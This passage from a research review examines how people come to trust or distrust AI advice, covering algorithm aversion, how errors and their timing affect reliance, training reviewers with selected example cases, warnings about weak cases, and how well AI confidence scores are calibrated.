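These people had seen far more than one error. The student model's forecasts came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer only about 18% of the time, judging by the average bonus they would have earned ($1.78 out of a possible $10). People who had not seen the model perform guessed 47%, while those who had seen it guessed 28%, or 37% if they had also made forecasts themselves. Seeing the misses therefore made their trust better calibrated, but their decisions got worse.

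One reason is that people who had seen both sets of forecasts still greatly overestimated their own accuracy. They thought their forecasts came within 5 percentiles of the actual result 32% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%. On average, they still rated the model slightly above themselves, yet three-quarters of them bet on their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Apparently, a model has to look clearly better before most people will let it decide.

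Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation for the results is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Confidence ratings support this. In all four studies that tested it, seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in the model. Seeing the human perform lowered their confidence in the human in only one of the four.

Another of their measures fits less well. In the airline task, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. People who had seen the model perform expected 15 from it, and people who had seen their own forecasts expected 8 from themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. On this measure, then, people's expectations of themselves and of the model both fell by about half, and the model may have disappointed them mainly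 because they had expected so much of it.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) suggest in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines don't make mistakes, so any mistake counts heavily against them. Nearly 275 people took part in one of three experiments on a visual detection task, with help from an automated aid or another person. Participants tended to rely on themselves, and some refused the automated aid even when they knew it made fewer errors than they did. They favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but were more likely to rely too little on the automated ones during the task.

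If surprise is the problem, explaining the errors might help. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students who had seen an aid make errors distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. But the explanation also increased reliance where it was not warranted, and there was no sign that it helped students pick out the wrong outputs.

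### A total or a series of misses

The speed-dating experiments seem to contradict these results, because people followed a model more after learning its score, even when the score fell short of the stated accuracy. But those participants saw only the model's total score alongside their own, whereas Dietvorst's participants watched the model err repeatedly.

Perhaps people compare the model with themselves when they see a total, but focus on the misses when they see a series of them. If so, error statistics and worked cases could have opposite effects on reliance even when they describe the same performance. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed. A yes-or-no prediction is often exactly right, but a percentile forecast almost never is. A fair test would show the model's record to one group as a total and to another case by case.

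Unlike most reviewers, Dietvorst's participants also had to accept or reject all the model's forecasts at once, before seeing any of them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up, found that people choose an imperfect algorithm more often if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Most reviewers can change an output, so they may be less ready to abandon an AI than the original studies suggest.

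### People who prefer the algorithm

In other experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told some that an algorithm had estimated 163 pounds and the rest that other people had, and let them all guess again. Those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, and the rest moved 30%. The algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses, so both descriptions were true.

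The same thing happened with forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of whether two strangers would like each other (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last result, the researchers expected people to give less weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people.

These findings conflict with Dietvorst's less than the titles suggest. Logg's participants had no information about the algorithm's past performance, and 65% of Dietvorst's participants in the same position chose the student model. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, when it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

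Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as reviewers often do. A sample of 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did and were less accurate as a result.

Two more recent conference papers challenge Dietvorst more directly. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*) gave people feedback showing that an algorithm was good but imperfect, which is when aversion should appear. In two preregistered studies, people still gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Schultze (*Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*) found the same in a preregistered experiment. He adds that few such experiments had found aversion, and that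 those that did had methodological problems. Schultze also co-authored the first paper, so the two are not independent evidence.

Both sides could be right, because they make different comparisons. Dietvorst compared people who had seen an algorithm err with people who had not, while Darrah compared an algorithm with a human adviser who gave identical advice. Someone might trust an algorithm less after seeing it fail and still prefer it to a person with the same record. But this does not explain why people who had seen the student model beat a stranger became less willing to bet on it. The form of the decision may matter here, because moving part of the way towards advice is a smaller commitment than staking all one's pay on a model.

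### From one task to another

When an AI does several jobs, its failures at one may affect how reviewers treat the others. In the Berlin experiments, people mostly limited their extra checking to the function that had failed. But Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that errors in one task changed what people did in another.

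Their 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops needed. For one crop, they had a simple rule that made their own predictions fairly accurate. The other crop was much harder, and they had to work out a rule from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to a simulated AI. The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops for some participants, and made systematic errors on one of the crops for others.

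When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people delegated less of the easy crop to it, although its predictions for the easy crop had not gotten worse. When it made errors on the easy crop, people tended to delegate more of the hard one. General distrust can explain only the first result. Perhaps people who saw the AI fail at a task they could do themselves kept the easy crop and left the hard one to the AI, but the experiment did not test this.

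Erlei and colleagues treat both effects as violations of a principle of rational choice, which holds that the AI's performance on one crop should not affect decisions about the other. The principle applies only if errors on one crop carry no information about the other, as in the experiment, where the researchers set the AI's performance on each crop separately. In ordinary use, errors on one task often do carry information about another. A programmer who finds that a coding assistant invents function names has some reason to doubt its summaries of documentation, at least until they have checked a few. It helps a reviewer to ask whether the two tasks can fail for the same reason.

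Erlei and colleagues also compared an AI that was often slightly off with one that was usually exact but occasionally very wrong. They found moderate evidence that people delegated more of the hard predictions to the AI that was often slightly off. The difference seemed to come from people feeling less sure of themselves when exact predictions were almost impossible, so they may not have been punishing the other AI for its rare large errors.

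### An early error or a late one

If an AI's reliability is constant, it makes no statistical difference whether its one error came first or last. Either way, 13 correct outputs out of 14 is weak evidence, consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. A late error deserves more weight only if the AI may have changed, for instance after an update.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch a simulated classifier label 14 images, either to find military threats or to protect children on social media. In most groups, the classifier raised one false alarm, either severe or mild, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from one to five. One participant said the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

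Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. In the military version, trust was about 0.85 points lower after a final severe error than after no errors. In the social media version, trust did not differ significantly between groups.

The evidence that order matters is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Averaged over both kinds of error, trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. The significant differences that Freel and colleagues list do not include the one between a severe error at the start and the same kind of error at the end, which is the comparison that isolates order. When they left out people who had seen no error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = .047), and whether it depended on severity was not significant (p = .08). Each of the sixteen groups had about 23 of the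 364 people.

Earlier studies disagree as well. Erlei and colleagues cite several in which people reacted more strongly to early errors, and Freel and colleagues cite robot experiments with results in both directions. Some of the conflict may come from when researchers measure trust. Freel's participants gave their ratings straight after the last image, so a late error was fresh and no later success had offset it. In the social media version, some people who saw a severe error at the start said they had changed their minds as the correct answers accumulated. Participants in this experiment didn't go on to accept or reject outputs, so it measures trust and not reliance. It also can't show whether the effect of a late error lasts until the next day.

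### What people remember a day later

Economists have measured how quickly people forget statistics and stories, though not for AI advice. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann had people estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. Participants knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible guess before seeing any evidence was 50%.

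Each person then considered three products. For one, they read a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, which gave the verdict of one randomly chosen review and six or seven sentences about the experience behind it. In one story, Justin had stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. For the third, they learned nothing more. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and their chance of winning $30 depended on their accuracy.

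Based only on the counts, those two examples should move beliefs equally. Four positive reviews out of 13 imply a chance of about (4 + 1)/(13 + 2), or one in three, that another review is positive. One negative review implies (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), also one in three. Justin's story may deserve extra weight, because other customers might get the same fish and the same waiter. The design allows for this because participants' first estimates already reflected whatever weight they gave the story. They learned nothing new overnight, so any change by the next day must come from memory.

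After a day, the effect of statistics on beliefs had faded by 73% and the effect of stories by 32%. At those rates, a statistic that lowered someone's estimate from 50% to 33% would leave it at about 45% the next day, while a story with the same initial effect would leave it at about 39%.

In Graeber and colleagues' 2022 working paper, participants mostly either remembered the information or forgot it entirely. They failed to retrieve it in 73% of cases with statistics and 39% with stories. When they correctly remembered what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive or negative, statistics and stories lasted about equally well.

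Graeber and colleagues explain this with a theory in which recall depends on cues. A cue, here the product's name, brings back memories that resemble it or are linked to it. Other memories that resemble the cue compete with the right one, which psychologists call interference. "4 of 13 positive" for one product is easy to confuse with "9 of 15 positive" for another, but few other memories resemble Justin's sushi.

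The researchers tested the theory by varying the amount of interference. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Stories faded more when they resembled each other, and both stories and statistics faded more when the products were similar. In another experiment, people who read a statistic also had to imagine a typical review. This did not change their first estimate, but it increased the statistic's effect on their beliefs a day later.

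The theory also suggests that a story is easier to recall if its content is closely related to the cue. The working paper found at most weak evidence for this, but the 2024 article reports that such stories were easier to recall.

If error statistics fade in the same way, an AI's false discovery rate presented in Monday's training may have lost most of its effect on a reviewer by Tuesday, while a colleague's story about a missed tumour still influences them. Someone who uses several AI tools with different error rates should be especially likely to mix up the numbers. An organisation can avoid the problem by showing the error rate whenever the reviewer makes a decision. The mock jurors judged a vivid miss less harshly after learning an AI's error rate, but the case materials included the rate, so they did not have to remember it overnight.

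### A fault that no longer exists

Developers replace AI models often, and a reviewer may remember a failure that the current version no longer makes. The closest evidence is from an experiment on false information about companies. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had given an invented company a positive evaluation. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story that supported it, in text or on video. They knew there was a 50% chance that the information was about a different company. They then found out whether it was, and gave a final estimate.

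Once people learn that the information is about another company, it should have no effect. A verdict alone still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point, and a verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points. The difference persisted when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, and even when they knew from the start that the information was irrelevant. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the stories with neutral ones, so detail alone did not cause it.

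Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story makes people imagine the company and brings similar companies to mind, which shifts their view before they consciously weigh the evidence. After the correction, they can discount the analyst's verdict but can't fully undo the shift. When participants described the company aloud, their tone of voice followed a discredited story about twice as strongly as a discredited verdict. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. People were also more confident in their estimates after false stories than after false verdicts, although the estimates were less accurate.

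By analogy, a memorable account of an AI's failure might keep lowering reviewers' reliance after the developer has fixed the fault, and telling them about the fix might not fully restore it. But neither study tested AI advice. The leftover effect was small, about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and Musolff's participants gave their final estimates in the same session, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

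A fixed fault also differs from a false story because the failure really happened. It is still some evidence of how carefully the developer tests its systems, and the fix may be incomplete. A reviewer may therefore have good reason to stay a little wary of the new version, at least until they have seen how it handles the kind of case the old one got wrong.

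## Training reviewers on selected example cases

Reviewers who learn about an AI from the failures they happen to see or remember can get a distorted picture of it. A trainer can choose the cases instead, as the Berlin researchers did when they planted failures in simulator training. With a record of the AI's right and wrong answers, the trainer could pick a few cases that show where it is strong and where it is weak. Reviewers might then learn which outputs to doubt, which they can't work out from an overall accuracy figure.

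### A model of what a reviewer learns

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a mathematical method for choosing the cases. They assume that people decide about a new case by recalling similar ones. In their model, a reviewer starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever they are unsure of their own answer, and each teaching example overrides that habit for cases that resemble it.

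In symbols, let z be the new case and K(z, zᵢ) its similarity to teaching example i. The example has a lesson rᵢ, which is 1 for "use the AI" and 0 for "answer it yourself". It also has a threshold γᵢ, which sets how similar a case must be for the lesson to apply. B(z) is the set of examples whose lessons apply to z, meaning those with K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ. The reviewer's decision is

r(z) = the lesson with the greater total similarity to z among the examples in B(z), or

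r(z) = g₀(z), the old habit, if B(z) is empty.

Suppose a reviewer has learned from one example that the AI is bad at questions about plants, and from another that it is good at questions about politics. A new question is about a president who collected orchids. If both lessons apply, and the question's similarity is 0.8 to the plant example and 0.5 to the politics example, the reviewer follows the plant lesson and answers without the AI. A question about chess resembles neither example, so the reviewer does what they would usually do.

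A reviewer should learn from an example to use the AI if the reviewer's expected error on that example is at least as large as the AI's.

### Choosing the examples

The program starts with no teaching examples and a large set of cases with known answers. It tries each case as a possible teaching example, with different thresholds, and simulates how the reviewer would then perform on the whole set. It keeps the example that reduces error the most, then repeats the process until it has enough examples. This is a greedy method, meaning that it takes the best available step each time without planning ahead.

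Greedy methods can miss the best combination, but Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much this one can lose. Let L(∅) be the reviewer's total error with habit alone, L(D\*) the error after the best possible set of m examples, and L(Dₘ) the error after the m examples that the greedy method picks. Then

L(Dₘ) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D\*) + (1/e) L(∅).

Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, the greedy set removes at least 63% of the error that the best set would remove. If habit alone leads to 100 errors and the best nine examples would cut them to 40, the greedy nine will leave at most 62. The proof relies on diminishing returns: an example helps less when earlier ones already cover some of the cases it would correct. It also requires every case within reach of an example to have the same lesson as the example. Finding the best set is probably impractical, since Mozannar and colleagues show that a more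 general version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

The guarantee assumes a reviewer who learns each lesson perfectly and uses the same measure of similarity as the program. It also assumes that the program has accurate information about where the reviewer tends to go wrong. In one set of simulations with 30 examples, reviewers finished 6 points below the best achievable accuracy when the program had full information about them. When it had none and the reviewers learned imprecisely, they finished 15 points below, barely better than the 17 points for reviewers who received no teaching.

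Careful selection also mattered less than one might expect. In a simulated photo-sorting task, four greedily chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, but eight random ones raised it to 95.3%.

### Nine lessons for crowdworkers

To test the method on people, Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 workers on Mechanical Turk to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. The workers could type an answer or press a button to let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some of eleven topics, such as plants, films and soccer, and always wrong on the others.

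Fifty workers learned from nine examples that the greedy method had chosen, without any information about the workers' own strengths. Each lesson had four steps:

1. The worker tried the question, with the option of leaving it to the AI.
2. The worker learned the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether using the AI would have been the better choice.
3. The worker saw two contrasting cases, one just inside the group that the lesson covered and one just outside it, along with ten words typical of the group.
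4. The worker wrote a rule saying when to use the AI.

Another fifty workers had lessons based on LIME, a tool that highlights the words that most influenced an AI's output. They answered nine questions with feedback and wrote rules, then looked at nine more examples, but saw no contrasting cases. The last fifty workers had no lessons.

Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The taught workers could read their own rules on the screen but had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it, while the untaught workers could see it first. The scores below give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

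| | Selected examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The taught workers did as well overall as the untaught ones, despite having less information. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves but not when to use the AI.

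The second half of this conclusion is well supported. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so workers who used it at random would have scored about 47 on the questions they left to it. Those who learned from the selected examples scored only 51. The untaught workers may have scored higher partly because they could see the AI's answer. If it matched their own, pressing the button saved typing, and a match is a good sign that an answer is right.

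The first half is more doubtful. Judging from the scores, the AI would have been right on about 42% of the questions the taught workers kept and about 36% of those the untaught workers kept. So the taught workers were no better at keeping the questions the AI would get wrong. They did well because they were more accurate on the questions they kept. Practice alone is unlikely to explain this, since the LIME group had practice too, but the taught workers may have left harder questions to the AI.

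The differences are also less certain than they look. The published margins of error are about the size they would be if all 750 answers in a group were independent, but each worker gave 15 of those answers.

### Learning the lesson and using it

Because the AI's weaknesses were simple, Mozannar and colleagues could check whether workers had understood them. Of the 50 workers taught with selected examples, 25 wrote accurate rules, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants," compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. This is the best evidence that the selected examples and contrasting cases helped, though the experiment can't separate their effects.

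Of the other 25 workers, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. One decided the AI was bad at comparing release dates, when the real problem was films. A single case has many features, and the worker has to guess which one matters. The remaining 11 wrote rules that had nothing to do with the case.

Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. They may already have been more careful or better readers, since the study did not assign who would understand the lesson. Even with the correct rules in front of them, they scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, 7 points better than chance.

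Real AIs rarely have such clear-cut weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues first examined a leading question-answering model of the time and found only a few small groups of questions on which it did noticeably worse, which is one reason they simulated an AI instead. The pattern that half the workers failed to find was therefore much clearer than most real ones.

### A card for everyone and lessons for some

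The next version of the training gave people the pattern instead of having them find it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a program searches for groups of cases in which people's usual reliance on the AI lowers accuracy. A language model describes each group in a sentence. The program then searches for cases that the sentence wrongly includes or leaves out, and has the model improve the description.

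The training also combines error statistics with worked cases. Participants first see a "human-AI card", which lists the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of case. They then have one lesson for each group of cases. In each lesson, they judge a case with the AI's output in view and learn whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see a description of the group, the accuracy of people and of the AI on it, advice on whether to use the AI, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

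Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on two tasks with real AI models. In one, people decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model that also explained its answers. During the test, some groups also saw live recommendations on whether to use the AI for each case. Another group in the traffic-light task had simpler lessons, in which they practiced on cases selected by an older method and received feedback but no descriptions.

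| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI and card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| The same, plus live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus simpler lessons | 80.4% | not tested |

Everyone saw the card, including people who had no lessons. The gain of 5.4 points in the traffic-light task (5.2% in the paper's introduction) is therefore what the lessons added to the card. No group used the AI without the card, so the experiment can't show whether the card itself helped. People with only the card and the AI did no better at spotting traffic lights than people working alone.

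The card for this task would have been hard to use. It listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% for pictures with none, but a reviewer can't tell which figure applies without first deciding whether there is a light. The false discovery and false omission rates would have been more useful, because the AI's verdict, which the reviewer can see, determines which rate applies.

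The gain also can't be attributed entirely to worked cases, because each lesson contained statistics about its own group. The experiment shows that lessons with local statistics, cases and feedback can help beyond a general card, but not which of these components mattered.

The descriptions probably contributed little. One covers "various outdoor scenes during the daytime or nighttime", with several cars, traffic lights and traffic signs, which fits a large share of road photographs. Several others are nearly as vague.

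Practice with feedback may explain more of the gain in accuracy. The simpler lessons raised accuracy to 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the card alone. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But accuracy differed by only 2.2 points between the two kinds of lesson, and a rough test on the published averages gives a p-value of about .25.

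A later reanalysis of many experiments, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), also suggests that feedback is important. It examined when people with an AI outperform both the AI and the people on their own. Explanations of the AI's outputs were associated with better joint results in experiments that gave people feedback, and with worse ones in experiments that did not. The two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways too. The paper argues that most studies underestimate what people and AI can do together because they give people no chance to learn.

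### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than the participants were, and because its explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already warned participants that an answer might be wrong.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure more closely. They first asked whether GPT-3.5's errors had any pattern to teach. For a group of questions, they define

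coverage = the AI's errors in the group / all the AI's errors, and

error ratio = the AI's wrong answers in the group / its right answers in the group.

A pattern is worth teaching if both its coverage and its error ratio are high. High coverage alone is not enough, because a group as broad as "complex problems" would contain many errors but also many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning that the AI is wrong at least one time in three. The exam contained patterns worth teaching, since all five mathematics subjects met this minimum, as did two health subjects that together accounted for 37% of the errors in health.

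Stringham and colleagues found that the 2023 program's descriptions matched the known weak subjects poorly. Giving a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common worked better in some cases, including mathematics. Some participants in the 2023 study may therefore have had lessons about the wrong subjects.

Stringham and colleagues also question the use of final accuracy to judge the training, because a reviewer may correctly expect the AI to fail on a statistics problem and still be unable to solve it. They therefore measured how well people could predict whether the AI would get a question right. The training improved these predictions but showed no such benefit for the joint accuracy of people and AI.

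This fits the formula from the first section, in which setting an output aside helps only if the reviewer does better on it than the AI. People working alone got 53% of the exam questions right and GPT-3.5 got 73%. Someone who is wrong half the time may still do better to rely on an AI that is wrong one time in three. So how well reviewers predict when the AI will fail is a fair measure of what they have learned, but an organisation that wants correct answers also needs them to be able to fix the failures they predict, look up the answer or pass the case to an expert.

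### Warnings about particular kinds of case

A developer who knows where an AI fails can also warn reviewers when such a case comes up, instead of training them beforehand. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". These statements give error statistics without a worked case, but they apply to a narrow class of outputs and appear when the reviewer is making a decision.

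The 225 participants detected fake hotel reviews, sorted satellite images or identified birds. A third had no AI, a third had AI advice, and a third had AI advice with the warnings. Everyone with AI advice read that the AI was 90% accurate, but Cabrera and colleagues had scripted its outputs to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items and only 3 of 10 items from two weak groups, or 73% overall. In the bird task, for example, it confused two kinds of woodpecker.

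In the review and bird tasks, people with AI advice and warnings were more accurate than people with no AI. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings, the comparison that isolates the effect of the warnings. In the satellite task, where people were about 90% accurate on their own, the three groups did not differ. With 25 people per group in each task, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

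The warning helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse than people with no AI. Those who were warned did as well as people with no AI, because they could tell the two birds apart once they knew they had to look.

In the review task, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they covered. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know what to do with them. But a review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's verdict on every flagged review and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The actual participants scored, on average, below the 73% they could have got by always accepting the AI's answer. Working out that the verdict should be reversed takes a little deliberative reasoning, and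 few people seem to have done it.

Warnings might also help when an output doesn't have one, since a reviewer can infer that the output is safer. Cabrera and colleagues report that people with warnings relied on the AI more for ordinary items, where it was 95% accurate, than people with the AI alone, but the difference was not significant. The warnings had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

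Both groups with AI advice read the false 90% accuracy figure, so it can't explain a difference between them. It does make the results harder to apply elsewhere, because the warnings partly corrected a misleading claim and might add less where the stated accuracy is true.

### A tutorial for overconfident reviewers

Some reviewers reject good advice because they overrate themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a tutorial meant to correct this by showing people their own mistakes as well as the AI's. The study started from the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did.

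The 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of the six. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right. Between the sets, everyone answered four more questions. For half the participants, these were a tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained why any wrong choices were wrong. The AI's advice was misleading on two of the four.

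People who had overestimated their score on the first set had followed the AI less. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 27% of the time (their RAIR), compared with 58% for people who had judged their score correctly. Part of this difference comes from how overestimation is defined, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, and a lower score makes any given estimate more likely to be too high.

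After the tutorial, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated themselves, a change that was not statistically significant, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made the second group overconfident, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing them its mistakes.

Chance could produce much of the same pattern without a tutorial. On six questions, luck alone gives people's scores a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. People who underestimated their score had often been lucky on the first set, and their luck would not have carried over to the second. Those who overestimated had often been unlucky, so their scores would tend to rise. This effect, called regression to the mean, also affects the finding that the tutorial made people's self-estimates more accurate, because the analysis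 left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right and could only have got worse.

One result is harder to explain by regression to the mean, which should bring two groups together without reversing their order. Among those who had underestimated themselves, the share of right answers they kept when the AI was wrong (their RSR) fell from 72% to 30%, below the 52% that the overestimators reached. However, the AI gave wrong advice on only two questions in each set, so this measure depends on very few answers per person.

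The fair test compares everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not. On the second set of questions, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or on any of five measures of reliance, after correction for multiple tests. Gains for some people may have cancelled out losses for others, according to He and colleagues, who recommend that tutorials show the strengths of both the person and the AI as well as their weaknesses. The AI was also wrong half the time in this tutorial, but on only a third of the test questions.

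### Keeping the lessons and updating them

Most of these experiments tested people minutes after the training, so they provide little evidence of how long the lessons last. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, studied retention in a related task, in which people learned to predict what a robot would do. Narayan used incorrect demonstrations of the robot's behaviour, much as teachers sometimes give pupils a wrong solution to find fault with. The results suggest that seeing incorrect demonstrations and explaining their reasoning help people remember how the robot behaves. This partly supports asking reviewers to write their own rules, even though half the crowdworkers wrote poor ones. A trainer could have reviewers write a rule first and then correct it.

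Lessons also go out of date when the AI changes. Stringham and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on school mathematics. For GPT-3.5, five kinds of problem met their standard for a pattern worth teaching, and together they accounted for 38% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, only one kind met the standard, and it accounted for 11%. Learning that pattern would not have warned a reviewer about the other 89% of errors. A lower standard would include more patterns, but then the AI would be right on most of the cases that reviewers learned to doubt.

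Developers may be able to describe a failure well enough to teach it to reviewers, yet still find it hard to fix. Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing one failure in a modern AI often causes new ones elsewhere, and that the training data needed for a fix can be expensive or hard to find. They see descriptions as a stopgap and suggest issuing new ones with each new version.

Another option is to update the information as reviewers work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI teammates, recommends showing where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject so far, instead of a fixed summary made before it was put into use. Such a record would reflect changes in the AI, but dividing it by subject often leaves too few cases in each to reveal an occasional error.

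## Confidence scores: an error estimate for each output

The reviewers in the last section received lessons and warnings about which kinds of output to doubt. Many AI systems can also give each output its own confidence score, as the AI in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did.

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer working alone would be right on 75% of any group of them. A reviewer who knows only the AI's average should accept everything, which gives 800 correct answers. But suppose the AI is right on 95% of one half and 65% of the other, and its confidence scores show which half each output belongs to. The reviewer can then accept the outputs marked 95% and answer the rest alone, which gives 475 + 375 = 850 correct answers.

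### Calibration and separation

Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, which Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, define by sorting outputs into bins according to their scores:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |share that are right − average score|.

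Good calibration doesn't guarantee that scores are useful. Here are three sets of scores that the AI in the example could give.

| Scores | Half that is 95% right | Half that is 65% right | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate for each half | 95% | 65% | 0 |
| The average for everything | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Over-confident | 99% | 90% | 14.5 points |

An AI that marks everything 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reviewer choose which outputs to accept. The over-confident scores are badly calibrated but still separate the two halves. A reviewer who takes them at face value will accept everything and get 800 right, while one who has learned that "90%" means 65% can get 850.

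Current language models can fail at calibration, separation or both. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open mathematical conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then estimate its chance on each. The estimates were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the task named in its title and found that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

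### Labels that help and labels that mislead

People respond to confidence labels, according to *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper that Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In their experiment, 184 people worked on 20 multiple-choice logic puzzles. They answered each one alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot.

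On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the AI's answer, high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. The other five had medium labels. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. Appropriate reliance was 47% with matching labels and 25% with misleading ones, on a measure from Cabitza and colleagues that also counts some changes in confidence.

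Fregosi and colleagues also compared how often people who had started with the wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. Their index, which is above 1 when rejection is more common, was 0.54 when the right advice had matching labels and 6.29 when the labels were misleading. A similar index for giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with misleading ones.

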